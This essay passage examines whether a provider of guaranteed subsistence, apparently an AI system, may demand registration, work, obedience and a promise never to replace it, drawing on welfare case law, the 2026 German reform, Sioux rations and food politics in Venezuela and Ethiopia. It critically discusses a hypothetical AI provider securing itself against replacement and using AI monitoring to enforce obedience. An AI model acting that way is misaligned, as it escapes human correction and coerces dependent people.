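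Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. If a kind master is almost certain to remain kind, they see little loss of freedom in his unused power. This could be a strong defence of an AI provider whose care for people was extremely reliable. But people would need good evidence of that reliability, and good treatment doesn't provide much, because a provider that was waiting for a stronger position would treat them well too. Pettit would add that even a trustworthy provider leaves people dependent on its will, and that they have reason to want a remedy of their own.

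### Tests for a racket

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about a standing arrangement. The last concerns forbearance, which here means refraining from harm. A shopkeeper who pays a gang gets only forbearance if all the gang does in return is not break his windows.

| Question | Neighbourhood gang | Regulated water company | Provider with the four clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the danger? | The gang | Nature, though the company controls the pipes | The provider, if it removed people's livelihoods or controls every other source of food |
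| Is there an exit option? | Close the shop or move away | A well or a tanker, at some cost | None at first, and clause D discourages people from building one |
| Who sets and can change the price? | The gang, whenever it likes | A public regulator | The provider, which also decides what counts as obedience |
| Can an outside party enforce the terms? | Not if the police are afraid or corrupt | Courts and the regulator | Only if some institution can overrule the provider |
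| Does compliance buy more than forbearance? | Usually not | Yes, running water | Yes, food and care, though clause C adds nothing to what the provider delivers |

A water company shows why no single question is enough to identify a protection racket. It is often the only supplier, and its customers would suffer badly without it, but it can't double their bills next month or demand that they stop criticising it. If it tried, they could complain to a regulator that can act without the company's permission.

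An outside enforcer also has to be independent in practice. Tilly quotes the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who thought that a ruler's legitimacy depends less on the people he rules than on whether other power-holders will back his decisions. If judges and police officers depend on the same supply as everyone else, and clause C applies to them, they would lose their food for opposing the provider. They may then confirm whatever it decides, leaving people with no real protection.

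The provider can answer the last question most easily, since it delivers meals, but a racketeer can also sell something real. Tilly mentions a mobster who may be a brothel's best protection against the police. Each clause also needs its own justification. Registration under clause A helps the provider deliver food to the right people, whereas a promise never to replace the provider does nothing to improve the food. In return for that promise, people get only the provider's decision not to cut them off.

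A provider becomes a racketeer when it creates or controls a danger and makes people accept its terms to escape it. If it neither created people's need nor controls the alternatives, its terms may still be exploitative and may give it a master's power, but it isn't running a protection racket. An exit option or an independent enforcer can prevent a racket, because people could then refuse unfair terms or have someone else ease them. A provider that arrived as a rescuer can therefore become a racketeer without changing its terms, if the alternatives disappear and it helps keep them from coming back.

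### The objection that every state fails

Modern states also do badly on some of these questions. They imprison people, set their own taxes and pay the judges who hear complaints against them. Leaving is expensive, and another state has to let the emigrant in. David Hume argued in 1748 that because leaving is hard, staying in a country doesn't mean consenting to its government. He compared people who stay to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

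An anarchist would conclude that every state is a racket. Nozick's *The Tale of the Slave* gives this conclusion some force. It begins with a slave at the mercy of a brutal master. The master then becomes kinder, punishes only breaches of stated rules, and later gives his slaves several days a week to themselves. By the end, ten thousand people have taken over the master's powers and decide by vote, and the slave can vote too. Nozick asks at what point the man stopped being a slave.

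One vote among ten thousand gives the slave very little control, so Nozick is right that voting alone doesn't solve the problem. Pettit would reply that people must also be able to contest decisions, through courts and other institutions that can force the government to change them. Many states provide this imperfectly, and some hardly at all. Where states fall short, the comparison with a racket is a reason to reform them and doesn't excuse the provider.

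Tilly treats the difference between a protector and a racketeer as one of degree. He also argues that popular resistance forced European rulers to grant protection and accept limits on their own power. A provider that needs neither taxes nor soldiers from people would have less reason to make such concessions, so people could not count on it to improve over time as some states did.

Democratic states also differ from the provider in how they treat people who disobey. A woman who evades her taxes keeps her food and medical care, just as the saboteur still gets meals in prison. Food, work and housing also usually come from many people and organisations, so a dispute with one office doesn't threaten everything she has. If the state became the only source of food and income, and could stop both when she disobeyed, much of this defence would no longer apply.

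## Which conditions on subsistence have courts and treaties allowed?

In 1964 Charles Reich, a law professor at Yale, warned that Americans were already becoming dependent in this way. His article "The New Property" listed what people got from government, including welfare, pensions, public jobs, professional licences, contracts and subsidies. The state had to follow legal procedures and pay compensation to take someone's house, but a pension or taxi licence counted as a favour, so officials could attach terms to it that they could never have imposed directly. Reich feared that the government would use such terms to get people to give up their constitutional rights. He wanted the law to protect benefits much as it protects property, so that officials could withdraw them only for relevant reasons and after a fair procedure, and could not demand a right in exchange.

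American courts soon accepted his point about procedure. They have been less consistent about the terms themselves.

### A hearing before the money stops

In the 1960s, New York City could stop a person's welfare seven days after telling her that it doubted her eligibility. She could object in writing, but she got a hearing only after the payments had ended. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that the hearing must come first. The majority opinion, which cited Reich, reasoned that someone wrongly cut off has nothing to live on while she appeals. At the hearing, the recipient must be able to speak in person, question the witnesses against her and bring a lawyer if she can find one. She must also be told the reasons for the cutoff, and the person who decides must be impartial.

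Later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court let officials stop disability benefits before a full hearing, partly because a disabled worker who lost them might still get welfare. By that reasoning, a benefit deserves the strongest protection when people have nothing else to fall back on, as in the country with the four clauses.

*Goldberg* governs how officials apply a condition but does little to limit which conditions a legislature may write. Two weeks after *Goldberg*, in *Dandridge v. Williams*, the same court upheld Maryland's cap on aid to large families, although the cap left some of them with less than the state's own estimate of their needs. The American constitution contains no right to a minimum income. In 1996 Congress replaced the main cash programme for families with one that explicitly entitles nobody to assistance, though states must still offer some kind of appeal.

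### Conditions that buy a right

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, a government may not require people to give up a constitutional right in exchange for a benefit, even if it could refuse the benefit outright. Oliver Wendell Holmes took the opposite view in the 1890s, when he was a judge in Massachusetts and rejected the complaint of a policeman who had lost his job for political activity. Holmes reasoned that the man might have a right to talk politics but had no right to be a policeman. By that reasoning, a government that need not provide a benefit may provide it on any terms it likes.

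The best-known case concerns a work requirement. Adell Sherbert, a textile worker in South Carolina, was a Seventh-day Adventist and kept Saturday as the Sabbath. Her employer dismissed her for refusing Saturday shifts, and the state denied her unemployment benefit because she would not accept other jobs that required Saturday work. In *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled for her. The majority reasoned that South Carolina had made her choose between her faith and her income, which was little different from fining her for worshipping on Saturday. The state could keep its work requirement, so someone who simply disliked Saturday shifts could still lose the benefit. In 1990 the court narrowed the protection for religion when it upheld Oregon's refusal of benefits to two men whose employer had dismissed them for taking peyote, an illegal drug, at a religious ceremony.

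*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) concerned a condition on speech. Congress funded groups that fought HIV abroad, but required each to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Some groups feared that this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government may decide what its money pays for, but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. He admitted that the line is hard to draw, because a legislature can always describe a condition as part of the programme, and repeated an earlier warning that free speech must not become "a simple semantic exercise". Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that a government may choose partners who share its aims.

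Scalia had written the majority opinion in *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), which requires a link between a permit condition and the reason for refusing the permit. The Nollans wanted to replace a small beach house with a larger one. The commission objected that the new house would block the view of the sea from the road, and offered a permit only if they let the public walk along their beach. Scalia accepted that the commission could have refused the permit to protect the view, or asked for a viewing spot, but he found that letting people walk along the beach would not help people on the road see the sea. Without a link, he wrote, quoting a New Hampshire court, the permit system becomes "an out-and-out plan of extortion".

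*Nollan* is a rule about building permits, and American courts have not turned it into a general test for welfare. But its logic is close to the distinction between what a provider needs to deliver food and what it takes as tribute.

### A poor woman's front door

In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Supreme Court held that New York could end Barbara James's welfare aid because she refused to let a caseworker into the home she shared with her small son. James had offered to answer questions anywhere else. Justice Harry Blackmun argued that the visit wasn't a search in the constitutional sense and would have been reasonable even if it were, since the caseworker gave notice, came by day, didn't force her way in and was there partly to check on the child. He added that nobody had compelled James to open the door, because if she refused, the visit would not take place and her aid would simply end.

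That last argument would also have defeated Sherbert's claim. She too could have kept her Sabbath and gone without the money, yet the court had ruled for her eight years earlier. Blackmun's argument that the visit was modest and served the programme is stronger. William O. Douglas, who dissented, took up Reich's question of whether the state may buy up rights with its largesse. He doubted that the court would have reasoned the same way about a rich farmer whom the government paid not to grow crops.

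Lower courts have not read *Wyman* as allowing every condition a state might put on aid to poor people. Florida required every applicant for family cash aid to pass a drug test, and argued that applicants consented by signing a form. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in *Lebron* (2014), because consent required to receive a benefit does not make a search voluntary.

### Why the power to refuse is not the power to set any terms

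The American cases do not follow a single principle, though scholars have tried to supply one. Kathleen Sullivan, a constitutional lawyer, argued in "Unconstitutional Conditions" (1989) that coercion can't explain the cases, because whether an offer coerces depends on a disputed baseline. She also doubted the relevance test, because a legislature can state its purpose broadly enough to make almost any condition relevant.

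Sullivan instead considers the effect of a government making the same bargain with many people. Rights maintain a balance of power between the state and its citizens, and that balance shifts toward the state when thousands of people give up a right in exchange for a benefit, even if they all do so willingly. The bargains also favor people who would have done what the state wanted anyway over those who would not. And because rich people can decline the benefit, poor people end up with fewer rights than others. Sullivan would therefore require the government to justify a condition that puts pressure on an important right as strictly as a direct ban.

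Richard Epstein, a libertarian who distrusts welfare programmes, reaches a similar conclusion from very different politics. He normally wants courts to enforce whatever adults agree to. In *Bargaining with the State* (1993), he makes an exception for governments, because they are often monopolists and citizens have to deal with them one at a time. A state that owns the roads may require drivers to answer in its courts for the accidents they cause, since drivers as a group gain from that rule. It should not be able to make them give up unrelated rights in order to drive. Epstein would allow conditions that leave people better off overall and reject those that let the state keep the gains for itself.

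Individual consent is a poor guide to whether a condition leaves households better off. Suppose 1,000 households are free to criticise their provider, and their criticism keeps it honest, which is worth 50 a week to each household. Each contributes equally to this protection, so when one stops criticising, every household loses 0.05 a week. The provider then offers each household 10 a week to stay silent. Whatever the others do, a household gains 9.95 by accepting. But if all of them accept, each receives 10 and loses 50, leaving it 40 a week worse off even though accepting was the sensible choice for each household.

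### The German judgment of 2019

German law, unlike American law, recognizes a right to an existential minimum, which covers food and shelter and also some share in social, cultural and political life. Judges have derived this right from two articles of the constitution, called the Basic Law. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 describes Germany as a social state.

The leading case on conditions involved a warehouse clerk who told an employer that he did not want the warehouse job the job centre had proposed and would rather work in sales. The job centre cut his benefit by 30% of the basic rate, then by 60% when he failed to use a voucher for a trial in a sales job. The basic rate for a single adult was then €391 a month, so the first cut left him with about €274 and the second with about €156. A third breach within a year would have ended all his payments, including those for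 rent. A social court in Gotha doubted that these rules were constitutional and referred them to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in 2016.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 5 November 2019* (2019) starts from the principle that every person has dignity and nobody loses it, even through serious misconduct. The state therefore cannot say that someone has forfeited the minimum. It also cannot divide the minimum into a protected core of food and shelter and a less important remainder that officials may withhold.

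The judges nevertheless allowed conditions. Public money is limited, so a legislature may reserve support for people who cannot support themselves, and may require those who can work to help overcome their own need. Such duties may serve only that purpose. The state may not use them to develop people's character or to "better" them, because officials have no superior insight into how an adult should live. A duty that could never bring someone closer to employment would be unconstitutional. In recounting the history of duties to work in Germany, the judges also noted that from 1933 several municipalities used welfare rules of 1924 to detain "work averse" people in workhouses and closed camps, which later became concentration camps.

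A legislature may enforce a legitimate duty by cutting benefits, but the Federal Constitutional Court applied an unusually strict standard to such cuts because a sanctioned person gets less than the minimum the state itself has defined while needing just as much. The legislature may use a cut to secure cooperation, but not merely to punish. The cut must be capable of achieving that aim, no milder measure may be equally effective, and the burden must be reasonable. The government must also have evidence of what the sanctions achieve. A legislature may rely less on assumptions about their effects the longer such rules are in force, and these had existed since 2005.

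The judges upheld the 30% cut because it would plausibly get some people to cooperate, but they required two changes. Officials had to be able to waive it in cases of extreme hardship, and it had to end once the person cooperated or credibly promised to, instead of always running for three months. The judges rejected the 60% cut and the total stop because they found no convincing evidence that these worked. Germany's Federal Employment Agency itself told them that total sanctions often proved counterproductive. Someone who has lost her home is less able to look for a job and may stop dealing with the job centre altogether.

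The judges left one exception, which the Federal Constitutional Court's *Sanctions imposed on recipients of unemployment benefits to enforce their cooperation obligations* (2019) summarises. If a person refuses a reasonable job that is actually available and would pay enough to live on, and has had a chance to explain why, stopping his benefits entirely can be justified, because he could meet his own needs by taking the job.

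The judges accepted a 30% cut to the basic rate because it is temporary and the person can end it, though they conceded that it is "in clear conflict" with the state's duty. This will not satisfy someone who thinks a minimum should never be reduced, and it is hard to reconcile with an inalienable right to that minimum. But even this compromise rules out most of the conditions a provider might want to attach to a food supply.

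### Three missed appointments

The judgment did not cover sanctions for missing appointments at the job centre, which come under a separate section of the law. Germany's legislature has since made that section much harsher for appointments missed on or after 1 July 2026 (*Dreizehntes Gesetz zur Änderung des Zweiten Buches Sozialgesetzbuch und anderer Gesetze*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026).

| Appointment missed without good reason | What a single claimant loses |
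|---|---|
| First | Nothing |
| Second | 30% of the basic rate, about €150, for one month |
| Third in a row | The entire basic rate for a calendar month, though the job centre still covers the rent |
| Third in a row, and she does not report in person during that month | Everything, including the rent, until she reports in person or her current period of entitlement ends |

After the third missed appointment, officials treat the claimant as unreachable. If she comes to the job centre during the following month, they treat her as having been reachable all along and pay the basic rate less 30%. If she lives with other claimants, they keep their own benefits, and the job centre pays her share of the rent through them, directly to the landlord.

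Members of the Green party asked the government how it could reconcile the loss of all support, including housing, with the right to an existential minimum. The federal government (Bundesregierung) replied in *Sicherung des Existenzminimums in der geplanten Grundsicherung* (2026) that this was an exclusion from the benefit, not a reduction of it, because only reachable people are entitled to it. An unreachable person regains her claim on the day she appears in person.

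The government also described safeguards. Officials must consider hardship before they record a third missed appointment, and a threat of homelessness could count as hardship. They should normally offer the claimant a conversation, which could be by telephone or at her home. When the Greens asked about someone in a coma, the government said it assumed the job centre would hear of such a case, perhaps from a third party.

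The Greens regard the law as a move from support towards control and distrust. They worry about its effects on vulnerable claimants, including people with mental illnesses, single parents and families with children. *Die neue Grundsicherung im SGB II* (2026), an article on the January draft of the law by the Hamburg social court judge Christine Osterland, cites research in which more than a third of claimants had received a psychiatric diagnosis within a year. Osterland doubts that job-centre staff have the expertise to recognise such illnesses, especially before a doctor has diagnosed them.

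Osterland's strongest constitutional doubt concerns another part of the reform, under which a person can now lose the whole basic rate the first time they refuse an available job, although the state still covers the rent. The government relies on the exception from 2019 but seems to have stretched it. The exception covers jobs that pay enough to live on, whereas the labour ministry's *FAQ zur Umgestaltung der Grundsicherung für Arbeitsuchende* (2026) also mentions jobs that would only reduce a person's need for support. The loss also lasts at least a month, even if the vacancy disappears sooner, but the judges had allowed a total stop only for as long as the person could support themselves by accepting the job.

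On the day the law took effect, the left-wing party Die Linke said it was examining a constitutional challenge, according to taz's *Grundsicherung löst Bürgergeld ab* (2026). Its co-leader, Ines Schwerdtner, argued that the 2019 judgment had already declared total sanctions unconstitutional. She was nearly right, but the judgment did not cover missed appointments and contains the exception for job refusals. Die Linke would also need allies to bring the law directly before the constitutional court, because only the federal government, a state government or a quarter of the members of parliament can do so, and the party has about a tenth of the seats. Otherwise a claimant must go through the ordinary courts, as the warehouse clerk did. His case took more than three years after the referral from Gotha.

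Brock (2026), in *Grundsicherung*, reports only one early ruling, and it concerns a different provision. In interim proceedings, a social court in Kassel stopped a job centre from applying the law's new cap on rent where there was no sound local limit on which to base it.

### A sanction under another name

The government's argument has some merit. An office cannot help people it can't contact, and it would be absurd to keep paying the rent of someone who has died or moved abroad. The government can also argue that a claimant can end her exclusion simply by coming to the office, and so has the power the judges demanded in 2019.

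But the rule also applies to a woman who is at home, opens her letters and answers the telephone. The law treats her as unreachable even though she can be reached. The *FAQ zur Umgestaltung der Grundsicherung für Arbeitsuchende* presents the rule as a way to deal with people who persistently refuse invitations, and explains the extra month of rent as a matter of proportionality. The aim of dealing with refusal suggests that the rule is meant to do more than establish where a claimant is.

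Any sanction can be reworded as a condition of entitlement. A law can say that a person who breaks a duty loses her benefit, or that only people who perform the duty are entitled to the benefit. She loses the same money for the same conduct under either wording. If judges accept the second wording at face value, governments can use it to avoid the 30% limit, the demand for evidence and most of the 2019 judgment. The provider in the example could do the same with clause B by declaring that anyone who misses a shift "counts as" able to support herself.

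A better test is whether the person's need has changed. Someone who has found a well-paid job or inherited a fortune needs less, so a rule that excludes them defines who the benefit is for. The woman who missed three appointments needs as much food as before. In 2019, the Federal Constitutional Court made this point against the government when it observed that the cuts responded to breaches of duty and not to any fall in need. The test is imperfect because some legitimate rules, such as a requirement to live in the country, also exclude people in need. But a rule deserves the same scrutiny as a sanction if it responds to disobedience, leaves the need unchanged and exists mainly to change what people do.

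### The international standard

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises a right to social security. Germany has ratified the treaty, but the United States has only signed it. In General Comment 19 (2008), the United Nations committee that monitors the treaty wrote that conditions for receiving a benefit must be reasonable, proportionate and transparent. It also wrote that a state may withdraw or reduce benefits only on reasonable grounds set out in national law and with due process, which includes notice, reasons and a way to appeal.

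The committee also says that a state should under no circumstances deprive someone of the minimum essential level of benefits, meaning enough for basic health care, housing, water, food and the most basic education. This is stricter than the German judgment, which allows benefits to be cut temporarily below the minimum and, in one situation, stopped entirely. The German basic rate is probably more generous than the committee's essential level, which would make the difference smaller.

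General comments interpret the treaty but do not bind states as its text does. Governments often ignore them, and citing one in an American court would not help a claimant. They are useful mainly as evidence of what an international body of experts considers the least a right to subsistence can mean.

### Clauses A and B under these tests

The American, German and international rules differ a good deal, but they lead to roughly the same questions.

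| Test | Where it comes from | Clause A: register and prove need | Clause B: twenty hours of assigned activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the condition serve the purpose of the benefit? | *Nollan*; the German judgment | Yes, if the supply is only for people in need | Only if the activities help people to support themselves |
| Does it leave people's other rights alone? | *Sherbert*; the 2013 case on speech | Mostly, unless proof requires intrusive inspection | Only with exceptions for religion, family and the like |
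| Is the loss limited, with room for hardship and evidence that it works? | The German judgment; General Comment 19 | No, a missed date costs everything | No, a missed shift costs everything |
| Does the person get a hearing before the supply stops? | *Goldberg* | Not as written | Not as written |
| Can she end the loss by her own reasonable conduct? | The German judgment | Yes, if late registration restores the supply | Not if she cannot leave her father |

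A legislature could fairly easily amend clause A so that the man with no fixed address kept his food until an official had spoken to him, and could renew whenever he turned up. It is less clear that the demand for proof is justified. German judges accept means tests because the tests reserve scarce public money for people in real need. In a country where machines produce plenty and nearly everyone qualifies, a yearly test would catch few people who don't need the supply and would still cut off some who do.

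American courts would probably uphold the core of Clause B. They have never found a constitutional right to subsistence, and they do not ask whether a work requirement achieves much, so the woman nursing her father would be excused only if the legislature had written an exemption that covered her. German law already excuses people who care for relatives, and it would clearly not allow a total stop to payments for a missed shift.

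Automation creates a deeper problem for clause B in Germany, where the only legitimate aim of a duty is to help the recipient overcome her own need, chiefly through paid work. If employers no longer want human labour, assigned hours cannot do this. The duty would then be unsuitable, and even a 5% cut to enforce it would have no lawful purpose. A government could amend the law to give the activities another aim, such as civic service, but it would have to persuade the judges to accept an aim that they have not recognised as a reason for cutting the minimum. It could not claim that the activities were good for people's character.

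Clauses C and D raise the harder matter of loyalty, which has its own history in benefit law and in the law of war.

### Providers that are not states

All these rules restrain governments, and they may help little against a company. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private electricity company in Pennsylvania had disconnected Catherine Jackson for not paying her bills. She argued that it owed her notice and a hearing, as a public body would. The US Supreme Court held that the company's decision was not an act of the state, even though the company held a state licence, was extensively regulated and had something close to a monopoly. A company that supplied the guaranteed minimum would very likely rely on this case.

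Recipients could cite *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946) in reply. A shipbuilding company owned the whole town of Chickasaw, including its streets, and had a Jehovah's Witness, Grace Marsh, arrested for handing out religious literature on the pavement. The Supreme Court ruled that a company running a town must respect free speech there. A provider that housed, fed and treated a whole population would somewhat resemble the owner of Chickasaw, but American judges have since read *Marsh* narrowly.

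German judges go somewhat further. In 2018 they ruled on the case of a football fan whom clubs had banned from every major stadium. They held that a private body with the power to exclude people from an important part of social life needs an objective reason for doing so and must normally hear the person first. The fan lost, but the principle would apply much more strongly to food.

A legislature could write the same tests into the provider's licence, let recipients sue under them and empower courts to order the supply to continue during a dispute. It could do this without waiting for judges to rule that constitutional rights bind companies. General Comment 19 supports such regulation, holding that states remain responsible when private bodies run social security and must regulate them through independent monitoring and penalties.

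Court orders are harder to enforce when the provider is an AI. If a company owns the system, a judge can order the company's directors to restore a household's food, and fine or imprison them if they refuse. This works only if the directors can overrule the system. If they can't, or if the system has no owner, someone else must be able to take over the farms and power stations and run them. Giving the AI legal personality would let people sue it, but would not make the court's orders easier to enforce.

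## May a provider demand obedience and no rebellion in return for subsistence?

Clause C requires people to obey the provider and never try to stop or replace it. Governments have made food depend on political submission many times, usually without admitting it, but the United States Congress did so openly in an 1876 statute.

### The Black Hills

In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868, the United States set aside about half of what is now South Dakota for the Sioux, including the Black Hills. No later transfer of the land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult Sioux men signed it. The Sioux kept the right to hunt buffalo on some land outside the reservation. The government also promised a pound of meat and a pound of flour a day for four years to those on the reservation who could not provide for themselves. The Supreme Court recounts this in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*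 (1980).

An army expedition reported gold in the hills in 1874, and prospectors followed. The army turned some of them back until November 1875, when President Grant secretly decided that it should stop. A government commission had offered $6 million for the hills, but the Sioux leaders knew about the minerals and would not sell for less than $70 million. That winter, officials told Sioux hunters to return to the reservation by 31 January or the government would treat them as hostile. The weather made this impossible, and the army went after them. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but the army took the weapons and horses of those who later surrendered, so they could no longer hunt and depended completely on government rations.

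The Sioux's right to rations had expired in 1872, although Congress had kept paying for them. In August 1876 Congress declared that it would provide no more money to feed the Sioux until they gave up the Black Hills and their outside hunting grounds and accepted a plan to become self-supporting. Commissioners arrived in September with a treaty already written. They stressed that the government no longer owed the Sioux any food, and offered to trade rations for the land, for as long as the Sioux needed them. Only 10% of the adult men signed, but Congress enacted the agreement anyway in February 1877. The agreement also made rations conditional on children attending school and on people living on farmland working.

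The Sioux first sued in 1923 and lost in 1942. In 1975 the Court of Claims ruled that this defeat still barred their constitutional claim, though it said American history would probably never show "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings". Congress then let the court reconsider, and the court found that the conditions on the rations were "an attempt to coerce the Sioux into capitulating to congressional demands". The Supreme Court agreed in 1980. The award was the hills' 1877 value of $17.1 million plus 5% interest a year, for a total of about $105 million. The Sioux want the land and have refused the money, which has grown to more than $2 billion, according to Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*.

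The government had argued that it eventually spent at least $43 million on rations, far more than the hills were worth in 1877. The judges replied that they had to consider what Congress was doing at the time, and nobody in Congress had suggested that the rations were a fair price for the hills. A provider that had served good meals for decades might defend clause C with similar spending records, but those records wouldn't show that people had given up their freedom on fair terms.

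The commissioners were right that the treaty no longer obliged the government to feed anyone. But the army had just taken away people's means of hunting, so the government, like a protection racket, was demanding something in return for relieving hunger it had helped to cause.

The Supreme Court held that the government had taken property without just compensation, but it did not hold that Congress may never attach a political condition to food. If Congress had demanded obedience instead of land, the Sioux would have lost nothing with a market value and would probably have had a much weaker case.

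### Food boxes in Venezuela

In 2016, during severe shortages, Nicolás Maduro's government began distributing subsidised boxes of basic food through local committees known as CLAP, their Spanish initials. By April 2019 the monthly minimum wage was worth about $7 and bought less than 5% of a basic basket of food, according to the UN human rights office's report *Human rights in the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela* (2019). The government never wrote a political condition for receiving the food into law, but some hungry people told the office's investigators that the committees had left them off their lists because they did not support the government.

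People received other benefits through a "fatherland card". The ruling party's local branches, rather than public officials, kept the lists of beneficiaries. People told OHCHR that branch members monitored recipients' political activity, and some women said that fear of reprisals kept them from protesting or taking part in politics.

*Food, Technology, and Authoritarianism in Venezuela's Elections* (Penfold 2018) describes the card's role in the regional elections of October 2017, when the government put booths called Red Points next to polling stations so that people could renew their cards. Some voters said they had to leave the card at the booth and got it back only after voting. Organisers could see who had not renewed, and late in the afternoon they contacted those people. The government won 18 of 23 states, although polls had shown strong support for the opposition. Penfold thinks the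 cards and food boxes probably explain much of the result, but acknowledges that the accounts of pressure are anecdotal and that ballot stuffing may also have contributed.

CSIS's *The Maduro Diet* cites a survey in which 83% of pro-Maduro voters called the boxes their main source of food, compared with 14% of independents. Officials may have caused this gap by favouring supporters, but poor people may also have been more likely both to need the boxes and to back the government. By 2025 the boxes reached 81.7% of all households and 63% of those that were not poor, according to a household survey cited by the European Union's asylum agency, so many of the government's critics must have been receiving them. A provider can still have leverage when it feeds nearly everyone, as long as people believe it could stop.

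The leverage had limits. About eight million households were getting boxes at the time of the July 2024 presidential election, yet the opposition collected tally sheets that showed its candidate winning roughly two to one, although the electoral authority declared Maduro the winner. In August the government changed VenApp, an app for reporting problems such as broken water pipes, to let people report protests and dissidents.

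US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and Delcy Rodríguez became acting president. The food programme's deliveries stopped without a decree ending it, according to El Carabobeño's *Fin del CLAP dejó a jefes de calle sin el chantaje* (2026). InSight Crime's *How a Food Program Fueled Venezuela’s Organized Crime* (2026) describes a "silent dismantling". Curaçao Chronicle's *Delcy Rodríguez Condemns Political Pressure Through Food* reports that in October Rodríguez told a UN food forum in Rome that food should never be an instrument of political pressure between countries. Venezuelans who had spent years renewing their cards and voting as the party wished had earned no right to further food boxes.

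### Party loyalty and food aid in Ethiopia

In Ethiopia, foreign donors paid for much of the aid, while officials loyal to the ruling party decided who received it. Human Rights Watch's *Development without Freedom* (2010) draws on 2009 interviews with more than 200 people in 27 rural districts and two cities. Fifty people described officials using a work-for-food scheme, the Productive Safety Net Programme, as a political tool. Three opposition supporters in one village said they had done the work and then received nothing. One had built terraces, but his name was missing from the list when the wheat and cash arrived. Clause B would not have protected these men, because they had done their hours.

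Officials offered to "forgive" hungry people who wrote a letter regretting their support for the opposition. One man said he had joined the ruling party to get relief food, and had to show receipts for his party dues, about 50 cents a year. People who complained usually had to complain to the same officials who had refused them. A farmer in the north said he was told, "Your own political party can judge for you".

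The Embassy of Ethiopia's *Response to Human Rights Watch Report of 19th October 2010* rejected all the allegations as a repetition of earlier "fabrications". An American aid mission to seven districts had found no political discrimination in the safety-net programme, and the Overseas Development Institute, a British think tank, judged that abuses were local rather than systematic. Human Rights Watch found its witnesses through intermediaries, and most of those who complained about food aid supported the opposition, so its interviews can't show how common the practice was. But the government also made better evidence hard to get by detaining seven farmers before they could meet a researcher and deporting the researcher.

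Some of the unfairness may have had little to do with loyalty. *Political Connections and Social Networks in Targeted Transfer Programmes* (Caeyers and Dercon, 2008) found that rural households with close associates in official posts were over 10% more likely to get free food than households without such connections. This could be ordinary favouritism, which is unjust but gives people less reason to stay silent, because obeying doesn't give anyone a relative in office.

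The donors did not intend this, and a senior official who helped run the programme admitted that their monitoring would probably miss people excluded for political reasons. The local officials who kept the lists were in effect the provider, whoever was paying, because they could start or stop the supply.

### What it takes to enforce obedience

A provider that wants obedience has to find out who is disobeying. In *Perverse Accountability*, Stokes (2005) explains that this is hard when voting is secret, because people can accept a party's food and still vote against it. Parties in Argentina responded by placing workers deep in voters' social networks, where they could guess how individuals had voted. Stokes calls this perverse accountability, because voters answer to the party when the party should answer to them. She models it as a repeated game in which the party can't be sure how each person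 voted, so the party's success depends partly on how well it can monitor people.

Watching recipients takes a lot of labour. Szwarcberg, who studied local politicians in Argentina, cites an example from Stokes in which one Peronist party worker was responsible for about 40 voters. At that rate, a provider with 20 million adult recipients would need 500,000 watchers. In Ethiopia, people described five-household cells, each headed by a party member.

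Better monitoring would let a provider demand more with the same threat, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a woman rates the harm of never criticising the provider at 15, and the harm of losing part of her supply at 100. She will stay silent if the chance of being detected and punished is above 15%. If human watchers notice 10% of critics, her expected loss is 10, so she speaks out. If software notices 90%, her expected loss is 90, and the provider could make her accept demands almost six times as burdensome as silence.

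If she would lose all her food and had no other source, her loss might be 1,000 instead of 100, and even a 2% chance of detection would silence her. So clause C could frighten most people without advanced technology. Cheap AI monitoring would matter more for people who are unusually brave or have other support, and for enforcing small acts of obedience that nobody would have paid a person to check.

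AI would also remove the watchers' discretion. One Ethiopian farmer told Human Rights Watch that his village chairman had apologised, saying he had put the farmer's name forward but his superiors had removed it. Officials like him sometimes lose a form or warn a neighbour. An AI that reads every message could apply the rule to everyone, and its owner would not need the cooperation of half a million people who might refuse.

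Even if the ballot stayed secret, software might predict votes from other data. The EUAA reports that Venezuela's benefits platform already collected information on people's relatives, neighbours and bank transactions, which let officials map the connections even of people who had never registered. Such predictions would be unreliable for rare conduct. If 1,000 of a million adults were planning sabotage, a system that correctly flagged 900 of them but also flagged 1% of everybody else would flag 10,890 people. Of these, 9,990 would be innocent, so a provider that automatically stopped food to everyone flagged would cut off about eleven innocent people for each saboteur.

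### American loyalty tests

During the Cold War, American legislatures attached loyalty conditions to several benefits, though not specifically to food. In 1952 Congress passed the Gwinn Amendment, which barred members of organisations on the Attorney General's list of subversive groups from federally funded public housing. Local housing authorities told tenants to sign a statement that they belonged to no listed group, and tried to evict those who refused. Several courts stopped the evictions. The Supreme Court of Illinois reasoned that excluding such tenants did nothing to serve the programme's purpose of clearing slums and housing poor families.

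California gave veterans a small property-tax exemption, but only if they signed an oath that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force. Lawrence Speiser, a veteran and civil liberties lawyer, refused. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the US Supreme Court ruled in his favour. The majority thought withholding the exemption because of someone's speech in effect penalised that speech. They assumed, without deciding, that California could deny the exemption to people who had committed the crime of advocating violent revolution. But the state made each veteran prove his innocence, and a person with that burden will avoid even lawful speech that an official might misread.

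The reasoning applies much more strongly to clause C, because Speiser stood to lose a tax break, while recipients would lose their food. Even if a provider could cut off real saboteurs, it would first have to prove that they were saboteurs.

The court was less protective in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Ephram Nestor came from Bulgaria in 1913 and paid into Social Security for 19 years. He belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, when membership was legal. In 1954 Congress ended old-age benefits for people deported on certain grounds, including past membership. The government deported Nestor in 1956 and stopped his pension. The court upheld the loss of his pension by five votes to four. It held that workers have no property right in their future benefits, and that stopping the payments was not a punishment, because Congress could reasonably prefer to pay pensions to people who would spend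 the money in the United States.

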